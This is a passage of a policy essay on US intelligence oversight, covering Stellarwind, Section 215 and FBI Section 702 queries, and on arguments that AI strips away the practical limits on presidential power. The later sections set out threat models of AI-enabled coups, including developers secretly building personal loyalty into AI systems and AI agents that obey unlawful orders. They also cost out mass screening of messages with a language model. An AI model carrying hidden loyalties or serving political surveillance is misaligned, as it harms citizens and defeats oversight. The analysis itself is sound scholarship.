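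The administration briefed the FISA Court's presiding judge and a few congressional leaders on the programme, but not the other judges or the full intelligence committees. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of it until August 2002. Senior Justice Department officials forced some changes in 2004 by threatening to resign. The public learned of the wiretapping in December 2005, when *The New York Times* reported it after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request.

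By then the administration had started moving the programme under FISA one part at a time. The phone records moved in May 2006, under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed soon after the attacks of 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the FISA Court for business records "relevant to" an authorised investigation. The court accepted that nearly all the call records of the big telephone companies were relevant, because the NSA could not pick out unknown terrorists' contacts unless it had everyone's records to search. Most readers of the statute would think it covered only the records of a suspect, or perhaps of the suspect's contacts, and because the ruling was secret, the public did not know the court had interpreted it so broadly.

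The court allowed analysts to look up a phone number only if they had reasonable grounds to link it to terrorism. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the agency had broken the privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For about six months he made it seek the court's permission before searching the records, though it continued to collect them.

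Members of Congress could find out about the programme but could not discuss it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the PATRIOT Act. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir" and then "not wittingly".

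Three months later *The Guardian* published a court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its customers' call records every day. The newspaper got the order from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor who had copied a huge number of the agency's documents, many of them about Section 702.

The leak allowed the courts to hear a challenge to the phone programme. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had thrown out the ACLU's challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four, because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. After the leak the ACLU, itself a Verizon customer, could use the order to show that its own phone records were being collected. In January 2014 a majority of PCLOB concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme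 had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled for the ACLU in May 2015. Congress banned bulk collection under Section 215 the next month, and the NSA stopped it that November.

### Correction or legalisation

Goldsmith set out the best-known defence of the system in his book *Power and Constraint* (2012), a year before the Snowden leak. He begins by asking why Barack Obama kept most of the Bush counterterrorism policies he had campaigned against. In *Obama*, an essay drawn from the book, Goldsmith answers that the other branches had by then "vetted, altered, and blessed" nearly all of them. Reporters exposed secret programmes, judges ruled against the president, Congress rewrote the rules, and lawyers and inspectors general inside the government enforced reforms from the 1970s that most observers had assumed were defunct.

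On this account, leaks are part of the system. Harvard Law School's *A Harmonious System of Mutual Frustration*, a profile of Goldsmith, lists the journalists who exposed the warrantless wiretapping among the forces that checked Bush. The phone records programme fits the pattern well. After somebody disclosed it, a board examined it, a court ruled against it and Congress ended it. Goldsmith concedes that the process has drawbacks, such as harmful leaks and legal scrutiny that slows the government down, and says it is hard to know whether the benefits outweigh them.

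The main weakness of oversight is that it takes so long. The wiretapping stayed secret for four years and the bulk phone records for nearly twelve, as long as some of the programmes the Church Committee exposed. Senior officials also rarely faced consequences. *An Insufficiently Accountable Presidency*, a law review reply to Goldsmith, criticises a "thin theory of accountability" and points to high-level impunity for torture and for the secret transfer of prisoners. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies immunity for having helped with surveillance. The same law gave parts of Stellarwind a statutory basis (Nextgov/FCW, *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*), so correction largely meant changing the law to fit the programme.

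Schlanger's *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) defines "intelligence legalism" as a combination of substantive rules with the status of law, limited enforcement by courts, and a large role for lawyers. She credits this system with correcting the lawlessness of the years before the reforms, but objects that officials now ask whether they can legally do something and rarely whether they should.

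She gives several reasons in a shorter essay for Just Security, *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*. FISA requires the agencies to protect Americans' information only so far as this is consistent with the need for foreign intelligence, so even a slight need overrides the protection. Checking compliance also takes up nearly all the available attention. Of more than a dozen offices that dealt with compliance or civil liberties at the NSA and around it, she counted two that also weighed policy, and they were the newest and smallest. A court's approval also makes political change harder, because officials can cite it as proof that a programme is proper. She writes that when PCLOB declined in 2014 to call Section 702 illegal, its report had little influence.

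Other critics go further. *The Surveillance State's Legalism Isn't About Morals, It's About Manipulating the Rules*, a reply in Just Security by Jennifer Granick, a lawyer who writes on surveillance, argues that Schlanger was too kind. Glennon, in *National Security and Double Government* (2014), blames the structure of government, arguing that several hundred senior security officials make most of the decisions while presidents, Congress and the courts only appear to be in control. That would explain why Obama changed so little. Goldsmith explains the same fact differently, saying the policies had already been through the other branches.

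Schlanger's argument closely fits the history of the phone records programme. For years, lawyers and judges considered whether the word "relevant" could be read broadly enough to permit the programme and whether analysts were following its conditions. When a board finally reviewed the programme's results in public, it found that the programme had achieved very little.

Her argument fits "abouts" collection less well. In this practice, which RISAA later banned, the NSA collected messages that merely mentioned a target. In 2011 the FISA Court found that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and it required new restrictions. In 2016 the agency reported that its analysts had been violating those restrictions. It ended "abouts" collection in April 2017, while the court was still considering its yearly application. No leak forced the decision, and the NSA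 lost intelligence it had wanted to keep.

The court also still rejects applications occasionally. In February 2025 it rejected a new application to use Section 702 against drug trafficking, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The judge wanted the NSA's and CIA's procedures to state the stricter test that FISA sets for information about Americans. The agencies added the wording and the court approved the application seven weeks later, so critics can fairly reply that the collection went ahead.

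### FBI searches for Americans

The fullest public evidence concerns the FBI's US-person queries. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) traced their history in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). An agent must have specific facts showing that a query is reasonably likely to turn up foreign intelligence. From about 2016, Justice Department reviewers found more and more queries that failed this test, often because agents had not understood it. Agents could also search for many names at once in a "batch job", so one bad decision could affect thousands of people.

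In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as agents applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI began requiring written reasons for US-person queries, but let agents choose the reason from a drop-down menu. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021. Agents improperly searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. When the Justice Department reported that over three months the FBI had run no US-person queries solely to find evidence of a crime, the court said this "strains credulity".

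An April 2022 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described a "pattern of conducting broad, suspicionless queries" by the FBI, according to *Newly Released FISC Opinion Reveals FBI Misused FISA Section 702* (2023) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group. The court still approved the FBI's revised procedures. The public could not read the opinion until 19 May 2023, the date of ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023). President Joe Biden's intelligence advisers recommended renewing Section 702 but blamed the FBI's violations partly on "an abundance of complacency", according to Fox News' *Biden intel advisers back FISA Section 702 renewal*.

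The FBI changed its systems in the summer of 2021 so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. Agents had often searched the data by accident. The FBI then required lawyers to approve large batches of searches, and from 2022 its deputy director had to approve searches about politicians and journalists. In 2023 it introduced penalties for repeated carelessness. RISAA wrote most of these rules into law in 2024. The published number of searches fell sharply.

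| Reporting year | US-person query terms, FBI | US-person query terms, NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 3,755 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

Compliance rose as well. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) reports that 98.66 percent of FBI US-person queries followed all the rules in the year after RISAA. A one-page official summary, *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9 percent. From 2021 to 2024, the NSA followed the rules on choosing foreign targets at least 99.82 percent of the time.

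Defenders see this as the system working as it should. Reviewers inside the Justice Department found the violations, a court demanded changes, the FBI made them and Congress wrote them into law. DOJ OIG states that oversight brought the problems to light. Critics can answer that the correction took more than five years, and that the court kept renewing the programme despite its own complaints.

PCLOB's support also carries less weight than its name suggests, because the 2026 document is a staff report. The board never voted on it, since only one member was left. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) identifies her as Beth Williams, a Republican who stayed on after President Trump pushed out three Democrats.

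### What a query count and a compliance rate measure

The FBI counts the different search terms that identify Americans, not the number of Americans or searches. According to ODNI, one person might account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. A term that agents use a hundred times counts once. A company can also be a US person. If a batch job contains one American and 49 foreigners, the FBI counts all fifty as US-person queries.

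These rules can produce misleading totals. An older count, which included duplicates, fell from 3,171,012 queries in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half. PCLOB attributes almost all of the first figure to a few batch jobs by one user, who was looking for potential victims of a Russian cyber threat. Much of the drop was therefore unrelated to whether agents had become more respectful of Americans' privacy.

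A fall in queries can also overstate how much less Section 702 data the FBI is reading. The Justice Department told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that FBI staff may be going through the data by hand to avoid running queries. For a time, agents could also use a filtering tool to narrow their results to particular people without it counting as a query. And cutting a query does not reduce reading if the query would have found nothing, and in 2025 only 28 percent of the FBI's US-person queries returned any data.

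The count does not include collection. The number of foreign targets rose 30 percent, from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. More targets probably means more Americans' messages in the databases, but the government has never published an estimate of how many messages that is. By comparison, the FISA powers that require probable cause for each target covered an estimated 49 Americans in 2025.

Checking a compliance rate means checking both the number of violations and the total number of queries. DOJ OIG reports that Justice Department lawyers examined about 9,089 queries from the first year under RISAA and found 127 that broke the rules. Of those, 68 failed the basic test for a query: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the agent had not narrowed the search properly, and 18 because the agent had too little reason to search. Most of the other violations were searches made without a lawyer's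 prior approval.

The 9,089 queries were those that the FBI itself had labelled as US-person queries. If an agent wrongly labelled an American as a foreigner, the query would drop out of the calculation and also avoid the approval rules. In 2021 reviewers found more than 60,000 labelling errors, and in over 90 percent of them a US-person query had been labelled as foreign. The problem now looks much smaller. In a later check of 10,667 queries that the FBI had labelled as foreign, reviewers found 64 that were about Americans.

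The inspector general relied on the department's lawyers to say which queries complied and did not judge individual queries itself. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because reviewers in those years sampled only twenty to thirty field offices at a time. In one six-month period, one analyst's misunderstanding raised the FBI's overall error rate from 1.61 to 5.29 percent.

A compliance rate also gives every violation the same weight, so a mistyped telephone number counts as much as a search for a political opponent. The FBI ran nearly 3.4 million US-person queries in 2021, by the older counting method. A batch of queries on 19,000 political donors would have been about 0.6 percent of that total, so the compliance rate could have been above 99 percent in a year that included it. Such a batch would be harder to miss today, because it would be more than twice the Bureau's current yearly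 total of such queries and a lawyer would have to approve it first.

As Schlanger argues, even perfect compliance would show only that agents had followed the rules. In 2025 Dan Bongino, a former Secret Service agent and political commentator, was the deputy director who decided on searches for politicians and journalists. RISAA's ban on political appointees did not apply to him because the Bureau had appointed him to a career position, although he had not been a career FBI employee. Searches for prominent people and organisations in politics, the media and religion rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The total does not distinguish between searches to protect a candidate from foreign hackers and searches to investigate the candidate.

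### The cost of too much restriction

Defenders also warn that rules can stop agents from doing things they ought to do. Their standard example is "the wall", the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigators before 2001. At the time, gathering foreign intelligence had to be "the purpose" of a FISA wiretap, and officials feared that if prosecutors became too involved, judges would see the wiretap as a way around the ordinary criminal rules. The Justice Department restricted contact between the two groups in 1995, and many agents came to believe that they could share almost nothing.

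In August 2001 the FBI learned that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an al-Qaeda member, was in the United States. A New York agent investigating the bombing of the USS *Cole* asked to join the search, but headquarters refused because he worked on criminal cases. He wrote back that someday someone would die and the public would not understand. Two weeks later al-Mihdhar helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had been confused about the rules, which would have allowed the agent to take part.

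Because the officials had misread the limits they had, the case is good evidence that complicated rules can restrict people more than the law intends, but weaker evidence against having limits. PCLOB sees a similar danger in the falling number of FBI queries. It lists long forms, "audit fatigue" and fear of discipline for simple mistakes as possible reasons agents avoid legitimate searches. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied the reasons systematically, and the concern rests mainly on what staff have told reviewers.

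The potential loss is large if officials are right about the programme's value. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the NSA. PCLOB also says that searches for information about Americans helped stop several threats to life and infrastructure. *A new report on section 702 of FISA*, a pro-renewal post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says that some limits on checking foreign travellers against the data may be "overkill", but admits that too much is secret for outsiders to judge.

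### What would count as failure

Defenders and critics of the oversight system can cite the same violation as evidence for their view. If a reviewer finds that the FBI improperly searched for information about protesters, defenders can say the review worked, while critics can say the search should never have happened. To make progress, each side would have to say in advance what evidence would change its mind.

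Defenders would count deliberate political spying that the reviewers missed, or found and could not stop, as the clearest failure. Goldsmith's argument depends on watchers who are free to act, and he no longer assumes that they are. In *We have to deal with presidential power* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025; first published in *The New York Times*), he described the Trump administration's "comprehensive elimination" of legal and customary checks inside the executive branch. He still has some confidence in the checks outside it. Later that year, he and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, noted in Executive Functions' *Trump's Impact on Executive Power, Eleven Months In* that dozens of court orders were still blocking the administration's policies, and they called the overall record "more mixed".

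Critics would presumably have to accept that oversight limits surveillance if overseers had stopped a useful, lawful program because it intruded too much on privacy, without a leak to push them. The end of "abouts" collection comes close, although the NSA gave it up because the agency kept breaking the rules. Many critics apply a simpler test, whether a judge must approve a search for an American, and the system still fails it however few searches the FBI runs. In 2024, a House amendment to require warrants for these searches failed on a 212–212 tie.

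Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, although the lapse looked like the strongest limit Congress could impose. Michigan Public (2026) reported that collection continued because it runs on yearly approvals from the FISA Court. The court had renewed these on 17 March 2026, and they remain valid until March 2027 even without the statute, according to the Brennan Center. The lapse was also partly an accident, because Congress had been unable to agree on a renewal (EPIC, *The FISA Section 702 Debate*, 2026).

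Nothing on the scale of COINTELPRO's 2,370 approved actions has come to light since 1978. The improper searches of 2020 and 2021 affected more people, but there is no public evidence that agents used the results to harass donors or protesters. The Snowden documents did not reveal a campaign like the one against Martin Luther King either, though one document came uncomfortably close. In it, the NSA discussed using the online sexual activity of six Muslims it regarded as radicalisers to discredit them. All six lived abroad, and one was a US person.

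Smaller abuses have recurred since 1978. Between 1983 and 1985 the FBI investigated the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, which opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America, and collected information on its members' political activities across the country. The investigation became public in 1988 through a lawsuit over the files, and the Bureau disciplined six employees. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser, all of which the FISA Court had approved.

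It is hard to say how much of the improvement since the 1970s is due to oversight. Hoover died in 1972, and the FBI's domestic intelligence work was already shrinking when Levi's guidelines took effect. Later presidents may simply have asked for less political spying than Johnson or Nixon did. Most of the violations found since 1978 came from carelessness or from zeal in fighting terrorism, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if a president ordered the agencies to target opponents.

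Recent years are the hardest to judge because abuses can stay hidden for years, as COINTELPRO did for about fifteen. In October 2024 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for records of the FBI's Section 702 violations between June 2023 and August 2024. In June 2026 it was still arguing with the government over how many there might be (Cato Institute, 2026).

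## The argument that AI removes the practical limits on presidents

Most of the surveillance that the Church Committee exposed required many people. Several researchers argue that this need for people restrained presidents more than the law did, and that AI will remove that restraint.

Alan Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former national security lawyer in the Justice Department, argues in the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that "the real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the Army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies. Civil servants can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist it, and often do not know what the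 president wants.

He later set out the wider argument with two colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) hypothesise that better AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless someone takes steps to prevent it. A government can control data centres and software from one place much more easily than it can control millions of workers. The executive also has more tasks to automate than the other branches, and it can act on one person's decision, while Congress has to negotiate. All three writers accept that AI should have some role in government, and some of them want a large one.

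The same reasoning applies outside government. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who wanted to do something that large had to convince many people that it was at least acceptable, which a leader with an AI workforce would not have to do.

### Rozenshtein's five mechanisms

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI could add to a president's power. Four enlarge what a president can do. The other, central control of the bureaucracy, would make officials follow the president's wishes more closely, which would strengthen the rest.

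Emergency powers used to be limited because emergencies were rare and came to an end. Rozenshtein expects AI to let foreign adversaries attack power grids, banks and water systems far more often. In his example, a president responds to an attack by using AI to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, and the president's own AI systems might determine what counts as a threat. However, the old limit was already weak, since more than 40 declared national emergencies were in force when Rozenshtein spoke, and AI had little to do with them.

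His second mechanism is "perfect enforcement". The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and millions of regulations, and far too few officials to enforce them all. Prosecutors have to choose their cases, and the Supreme Court mostly leaves those choices alone because agencies have limited resources. Rozenshtein imagines a single system that finds every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and sends immigration officers a list of enforcement actions. A president could argue that the constitutional duty to "take care" that the laws are carried out permits or even requires this. The result would be harsher than Congress intended, because Congress set penalties assuming that officials would ignore minor violations.

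Rozenshtein concedes that such a system might be more consistent and accurate than human officials. Uneven enforcement is probably the greater danger to a president's opponents, because if an agency can detect almost everybody's violations, a president can choose whose to punish. Detection is also only part of enforcement, which still requires officers to make arrests and judges to conduct trials.

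The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, but the government used to need more people, time and money to produce more messages. AI can write a different message for every citizen at almost no cost. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027 in which a parent in Ohio sees warnings that the congressional investigation threatens police funding, while a law student next door reads that the investigation is a partisan attack on due process. He cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. But his scenario also depends on social media companies pushing news of the hearings down people's feeds, which they could refuse to do.

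To describe AI in national security, Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI system, whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain. The outer box is official secrecy, which keeps Congress, the courts and the public from seeing how agencies use the system. Congress can still hold briefings and cut off money, but these checks work only if someone can explain a decision and there is time to object to it. In Rozenshtein's example, a military AI system detects an intrusion into the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m. Within three minutes it has disrupted the attacker's air defences and power supply, under authority that officials delegated in advance. A duty officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day from the television news. Congress loses power in this example, but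 the president does not gain any, because the president did not decide on the counterattack either.

The last mechanism concerns unitary executive theory, the view that the Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. Legal debate over the theory is mostly about whether the president can dismiss officials. Rozenshtein regards this debate as secondary, because even a president who could dismiss anyone would have time to form views on only 20 or 30 major issues. He proposes that developers could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could then check every memo against it. The model would also predict the president's opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food. Staff could keep it accurate by asking the president to confirm a small sample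 of its answers.

Rozenshtein calls this a "cognitive proxy", and his interview with Jack Goldsmith in Executive Functions, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "oracle". In a response to Rozenshtein, *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) also expects a model centred on the Oval Office and warns that it could reshape how presidents make decisions and keep records. A prediction about wetlands permits is only a guess at what the president would think. The people who train the model would have much influence over that guess, and a president who checks a few answers a month would notice little of it.

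### What would go with the staff

O'Keefe and his co-authors also identify four things the government would lose if AI agents replaced officials. The first is officials' capacity to refuse orders. Officials have consciences, the law protects them if they refuse to break it, and they risk prosecution under a later president if they go along with a crime. AI systems have none of these reasons to resist, and by default their developers will design them to obey. The argument holds only if officials would otherwise have refused, and hardly anyone at the FBI did in the 1960s.

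Leaks would become rarer too. People inside the government exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the NSA's phone records programme. Developers will build government AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to give them the most controversial work. The programmes before 1975 fit this argument fairly well. SHAMROCK needed few people and stayed secret far longer than the Army's surveillance. But a small staff does not guarantee secrecy. Edward Snowden was one contractor, and he could take so many documents because the NSA kept them on computers.

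Courts would also have less time to act. A judge can often block a government policy before it does much harm, because the policy takes weeks or months to carry out. If AI systems act against thousands of people at once, the victims can only sue afterwards, and winning damages from the federal government is difficult.

The fourth loss is the ability to tell who is responsible. A victim can usually establish that a person is a federal officer, although immigration agents have lately worn masks. An AI agent could hack a rival politician's accounts without revealing who sent it. The FBI also hid its role when it sent anonymous letters in COINTELPRO, but a human agent had to write each letter and a supervisor had to approve it.

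### From a stronger president to a coup

Forethought, a research organisation, takes the argument further in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Soldiers in established democracies rarely take part in coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced enough soldiers, a leader would no longer need to persuade anyone to join a coup.

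Forethought identifies three sources of danger. Leaders could openly have AI systems built to obey them personally. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, could secretly build personal loyalty into AI systems, which could pass it on to the systems they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack and develop weapons. A president could gain from all three but could also be the victim. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project surrounds the White House with combat robots that are secretly loyal to him.

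A military coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. On command, Forethought worries most that developers may train military systems to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. A crisis makes this more likely, because the government will be in a hurry to deploy the systems.

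An executive coup is slower, with a leader working within the political system to remove checks until they can dissolve the legislature. Forethought expects cheap AI labour to help by letting governments use legal powers that they have never had the staff to use fully, including against opponents. Loyal AI systems could also replace officials who might refuse an order or report it, which would be especially dangerous in bodies such as electoral commissions. This part of Forethought's account overlaps with Rozenshtein's mechanisms of enforcement and central control.

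The two arguments need different evidence, however. Rozenshtein says his mechanisms need only today's tools or those of the next few years. Forethought's argument requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, which Forethought said in April 2025 was far beyond existing systems. AI has come much closer since then, but two of Forethought's three dangers also require governments and armies to use it widely. History is somewhat reassuring too. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but almost none were in mature democracies, and 80,000 Hours notes that democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship.

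### What it costs to read a million people's messages

Some arithmetic shows how much labour AI can save. Suppose an agency already has access to the messages of one million people, who each send 50 a day. If a human reader spends ten seconds on each message, reading each day's 50 million messages takes about 139,000 hours, or 17,400 eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, the wages come to about $4.2 million a day.

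A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 40 tokens a message, one day's messages contain 2 billion tokens. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 at a list price of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those rates, reading the messages would cost $2,000, and writing a five-token label for each would cost another $1,250. Instructions to the model would add a little more. Even a model ten times as expensive would cost about 1 percent of the human wages.

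The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, is the usual example of surveillance by people. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers, in a country of about 16 million. If every East German had sent 50 messages a day, reading them all at the same speed would have taken about 280,000 people, roughly the Stasi's staff and informers combined. A model could read the same messages for around $50,000 a day.

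This comparison makes AI look like a better substitute than it is. Informers reported conversations that nobody wrote down, and Stasi officers used what they learned to wreck careers and friendships. Informants were just as central to the FBI's domestic spying. A model can process only what someone has written or recorded, and the agency must first obtain it through a wiretap, a court order or a purchase of commercial data. But people now write down much of what they would once have said aloud.

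Checking the model's results takes people too. If it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it raises 50,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, these would occupy about 1,040 reviewers, a staff 94 percent smaller than the original office's. An agency willing to harass innocent people could do without the reviewers.

Rozenshtein gives a real example of a similar saving in labour. He says that in Project Maven, a Defense Department programme that uses AI to analyse video, 20 people now do work that once required 2,000.

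### What agencies did in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented change is in who can see government records. In January 2025 President Trump created a temporary organisation called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), with the businessman Elon Musk as its public face. DOGE's staff soon sought access to databases across the government, including those of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which hold records on tens of millions of current and former federal workers and job applicants.

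In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken privacy law by giving about twenty DOGE agents access to these records, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The government said the agents were modernising OPM's systems, but it could not explain why they needed personal information when earlier modernisation projects had not. Workers and their unions had sued in February 2025 and won a preliminary order that June. By the time of the ruling, many of the agents had left the government and OPM had withdrawn their access. The judge had not yet decided on remedies, such as requiring the government to delete any data the agents had copied. The case is about access to records, not AI, but it shows how slowly courts move even when people, rather than AI, do the work.

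Pooled records make AI searches powerful. In the early 1970s an advisory committee to Richard Nixon's health department warned that officials could build a dossier on anyone by combining records from different places. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*, points out that the committee took comfort in knowing that no system could do this at the time. The committee's principles helped shape the Privacy Act of 1974.

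Courts have blocked some government efforts to pool personal data and allowed others. A federal appeals court upheld a preliminary order that bars the IRS from giving taxpayers' information en masse to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, according to Public Citizen's *Court Blocks IRS from Handing Private Taxpayer Information En Masse to ICE*. Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court let another project go ahead after lower courts had blocked it over privacy and accuracy concerns. The administration had asked to use the system, called SAVE, to review state voter rolls, according to CBS News' *Trump administration asks Supreme Court to allow use of database*.

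ICE has gone furthest in turning pooled records into a tool for officers. Its software, ELITE, from the data company Palantir, draws on government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), internal ICE documents show that ELITE can map people who might be deported, build a file on each of them and score how likely an address is to be current. An officer's sworn testimony indicates that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, describes ELITE more modestly as a tool for tidying up address data. That description keeps ELITE out of the "high impact" category of AI, which has stricter rules.

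The public does not know how accurate ELITE is or how much it influences arrests. ICE gave new employees access to it before they passed background checks, and the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026).

The evidence that AI was used on civil servants' emails is weaker. Early in 2025 the administration sent federal employees an email headed "Fork in the Road", which offered them the chance to resign. Rozenshtein states as fact that DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. He also says that DOGE used AI on answers to a second email, which asked employees what they had accomplished that week. NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, published before the deadline for those answers, reported only a plan, citing three sources who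 said a language model would judge whether each person's work was "mission-critical".

A more serious allegation concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where Trump appointees told managers that Musk's team was using AI to look for hostile remarks about Trump or Musk in staff messages, according to sources in Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. Reuters could not confirm that the monitoring was happening. The EPA denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE but did not address the surveillance allegation. Even if the claim was false, it may have made staff more cautious, since one manager reportedly warned them to be careful what they typed.

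Other democracies have comparable systems. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and the platform China uses to police Xinjiang. They found weak human supervision and police use of administrative records in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected the features that help authoritarian rule to differ sharply between the two. The six cases cannot show how common such systems are, because the researchers chose them partly for how much public information existed about them.

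Most of this American evidence concerns enforcement and control of the bureaucracy. None of it shows an agency using a model of the president's views to guide its decisions, or an AI system launching an attack before any official knew. Those parts of Rozenshtein's argument and all of Forethought's are still projections.

### Unreliable models and slow agencies

Sceptics can point out that some of these projects went badly. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of all contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days, and DOGE used an AI tool to help. ProPublica obtained the code and the instructions given to the model. Experts who examined them found serious flaws, including the use of older, general-purpose models unsuited to the task. Sahil Lavingia, who worked at DOGE for nearly two months, admitted that there were mistakes.

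This objection is much weaker now, because the models available in late 2026 are far better than the ones DOGE used. In October 2025 Rozenshtein expected AI to produce advanced mathematical proofs by 2030 at the latest, and it was producing them within a year. Careless instructions and a 30-day deadline would still cause errors with a better model, but probably fewer.

The better objection is that adoption is slow. O'Keefe and his co-authors conceded in May 2026 that AI had yet to transform the executive branch and that the government is known for adopting new software slowly. At a conference that October, a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saved staff about two hours a week (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). That is about 5 percent of a working week, which is useful but far too little to replace the civil service.

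Remarks at the same conference suggested that staff cuts could speed up adoption. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Agriculture Department, said that after staff cuts it was "untenable" to keep a person involved in every AI task. He wanted AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. If Rojas is right, agencies may give up human checks because they no longer have the staff to do them, whether or not the AI is ready to take over.

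A president also doesn't need the whole government to adopt AI in order to misuse it. About twenty people gained access to OPM's records on tens of millions of workers, and a small technical team with the data would be enough for the example of the million people's messages. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt that a model of the president's wishes will soon run every department, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a few loyal officials could use AI to search for opponents.

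A different objection is that AI may weaken the president. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that control could pass to whoever runs the systems that draft documents and decide what reaches the leader, much as it once passed from emperors to their secretaries. Its example is an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, which insulated ministers from the harm until the scale of the injustice led to a royal commission. It suggests that a bureaucracy of people would have collapsed under the complaints much earlier. This is a fair warning to presidents, but it gives citizens little reassurance, because power would still move away from Congress and the courts. In the welfare example, the harmful policy also lasted longer because fewer people were in a position to obstruct it.

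Congress and the public could use AI as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI could help people understand government business that is now too complex to follow, and help legislators direct their limited attention to the agency decisions that matter most. A congressional committee with a few dozen staff might then read as much as an agency with thousands, though it would still have to get the documents from the agencies.

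## The argument that stronger presidential control is more democratic

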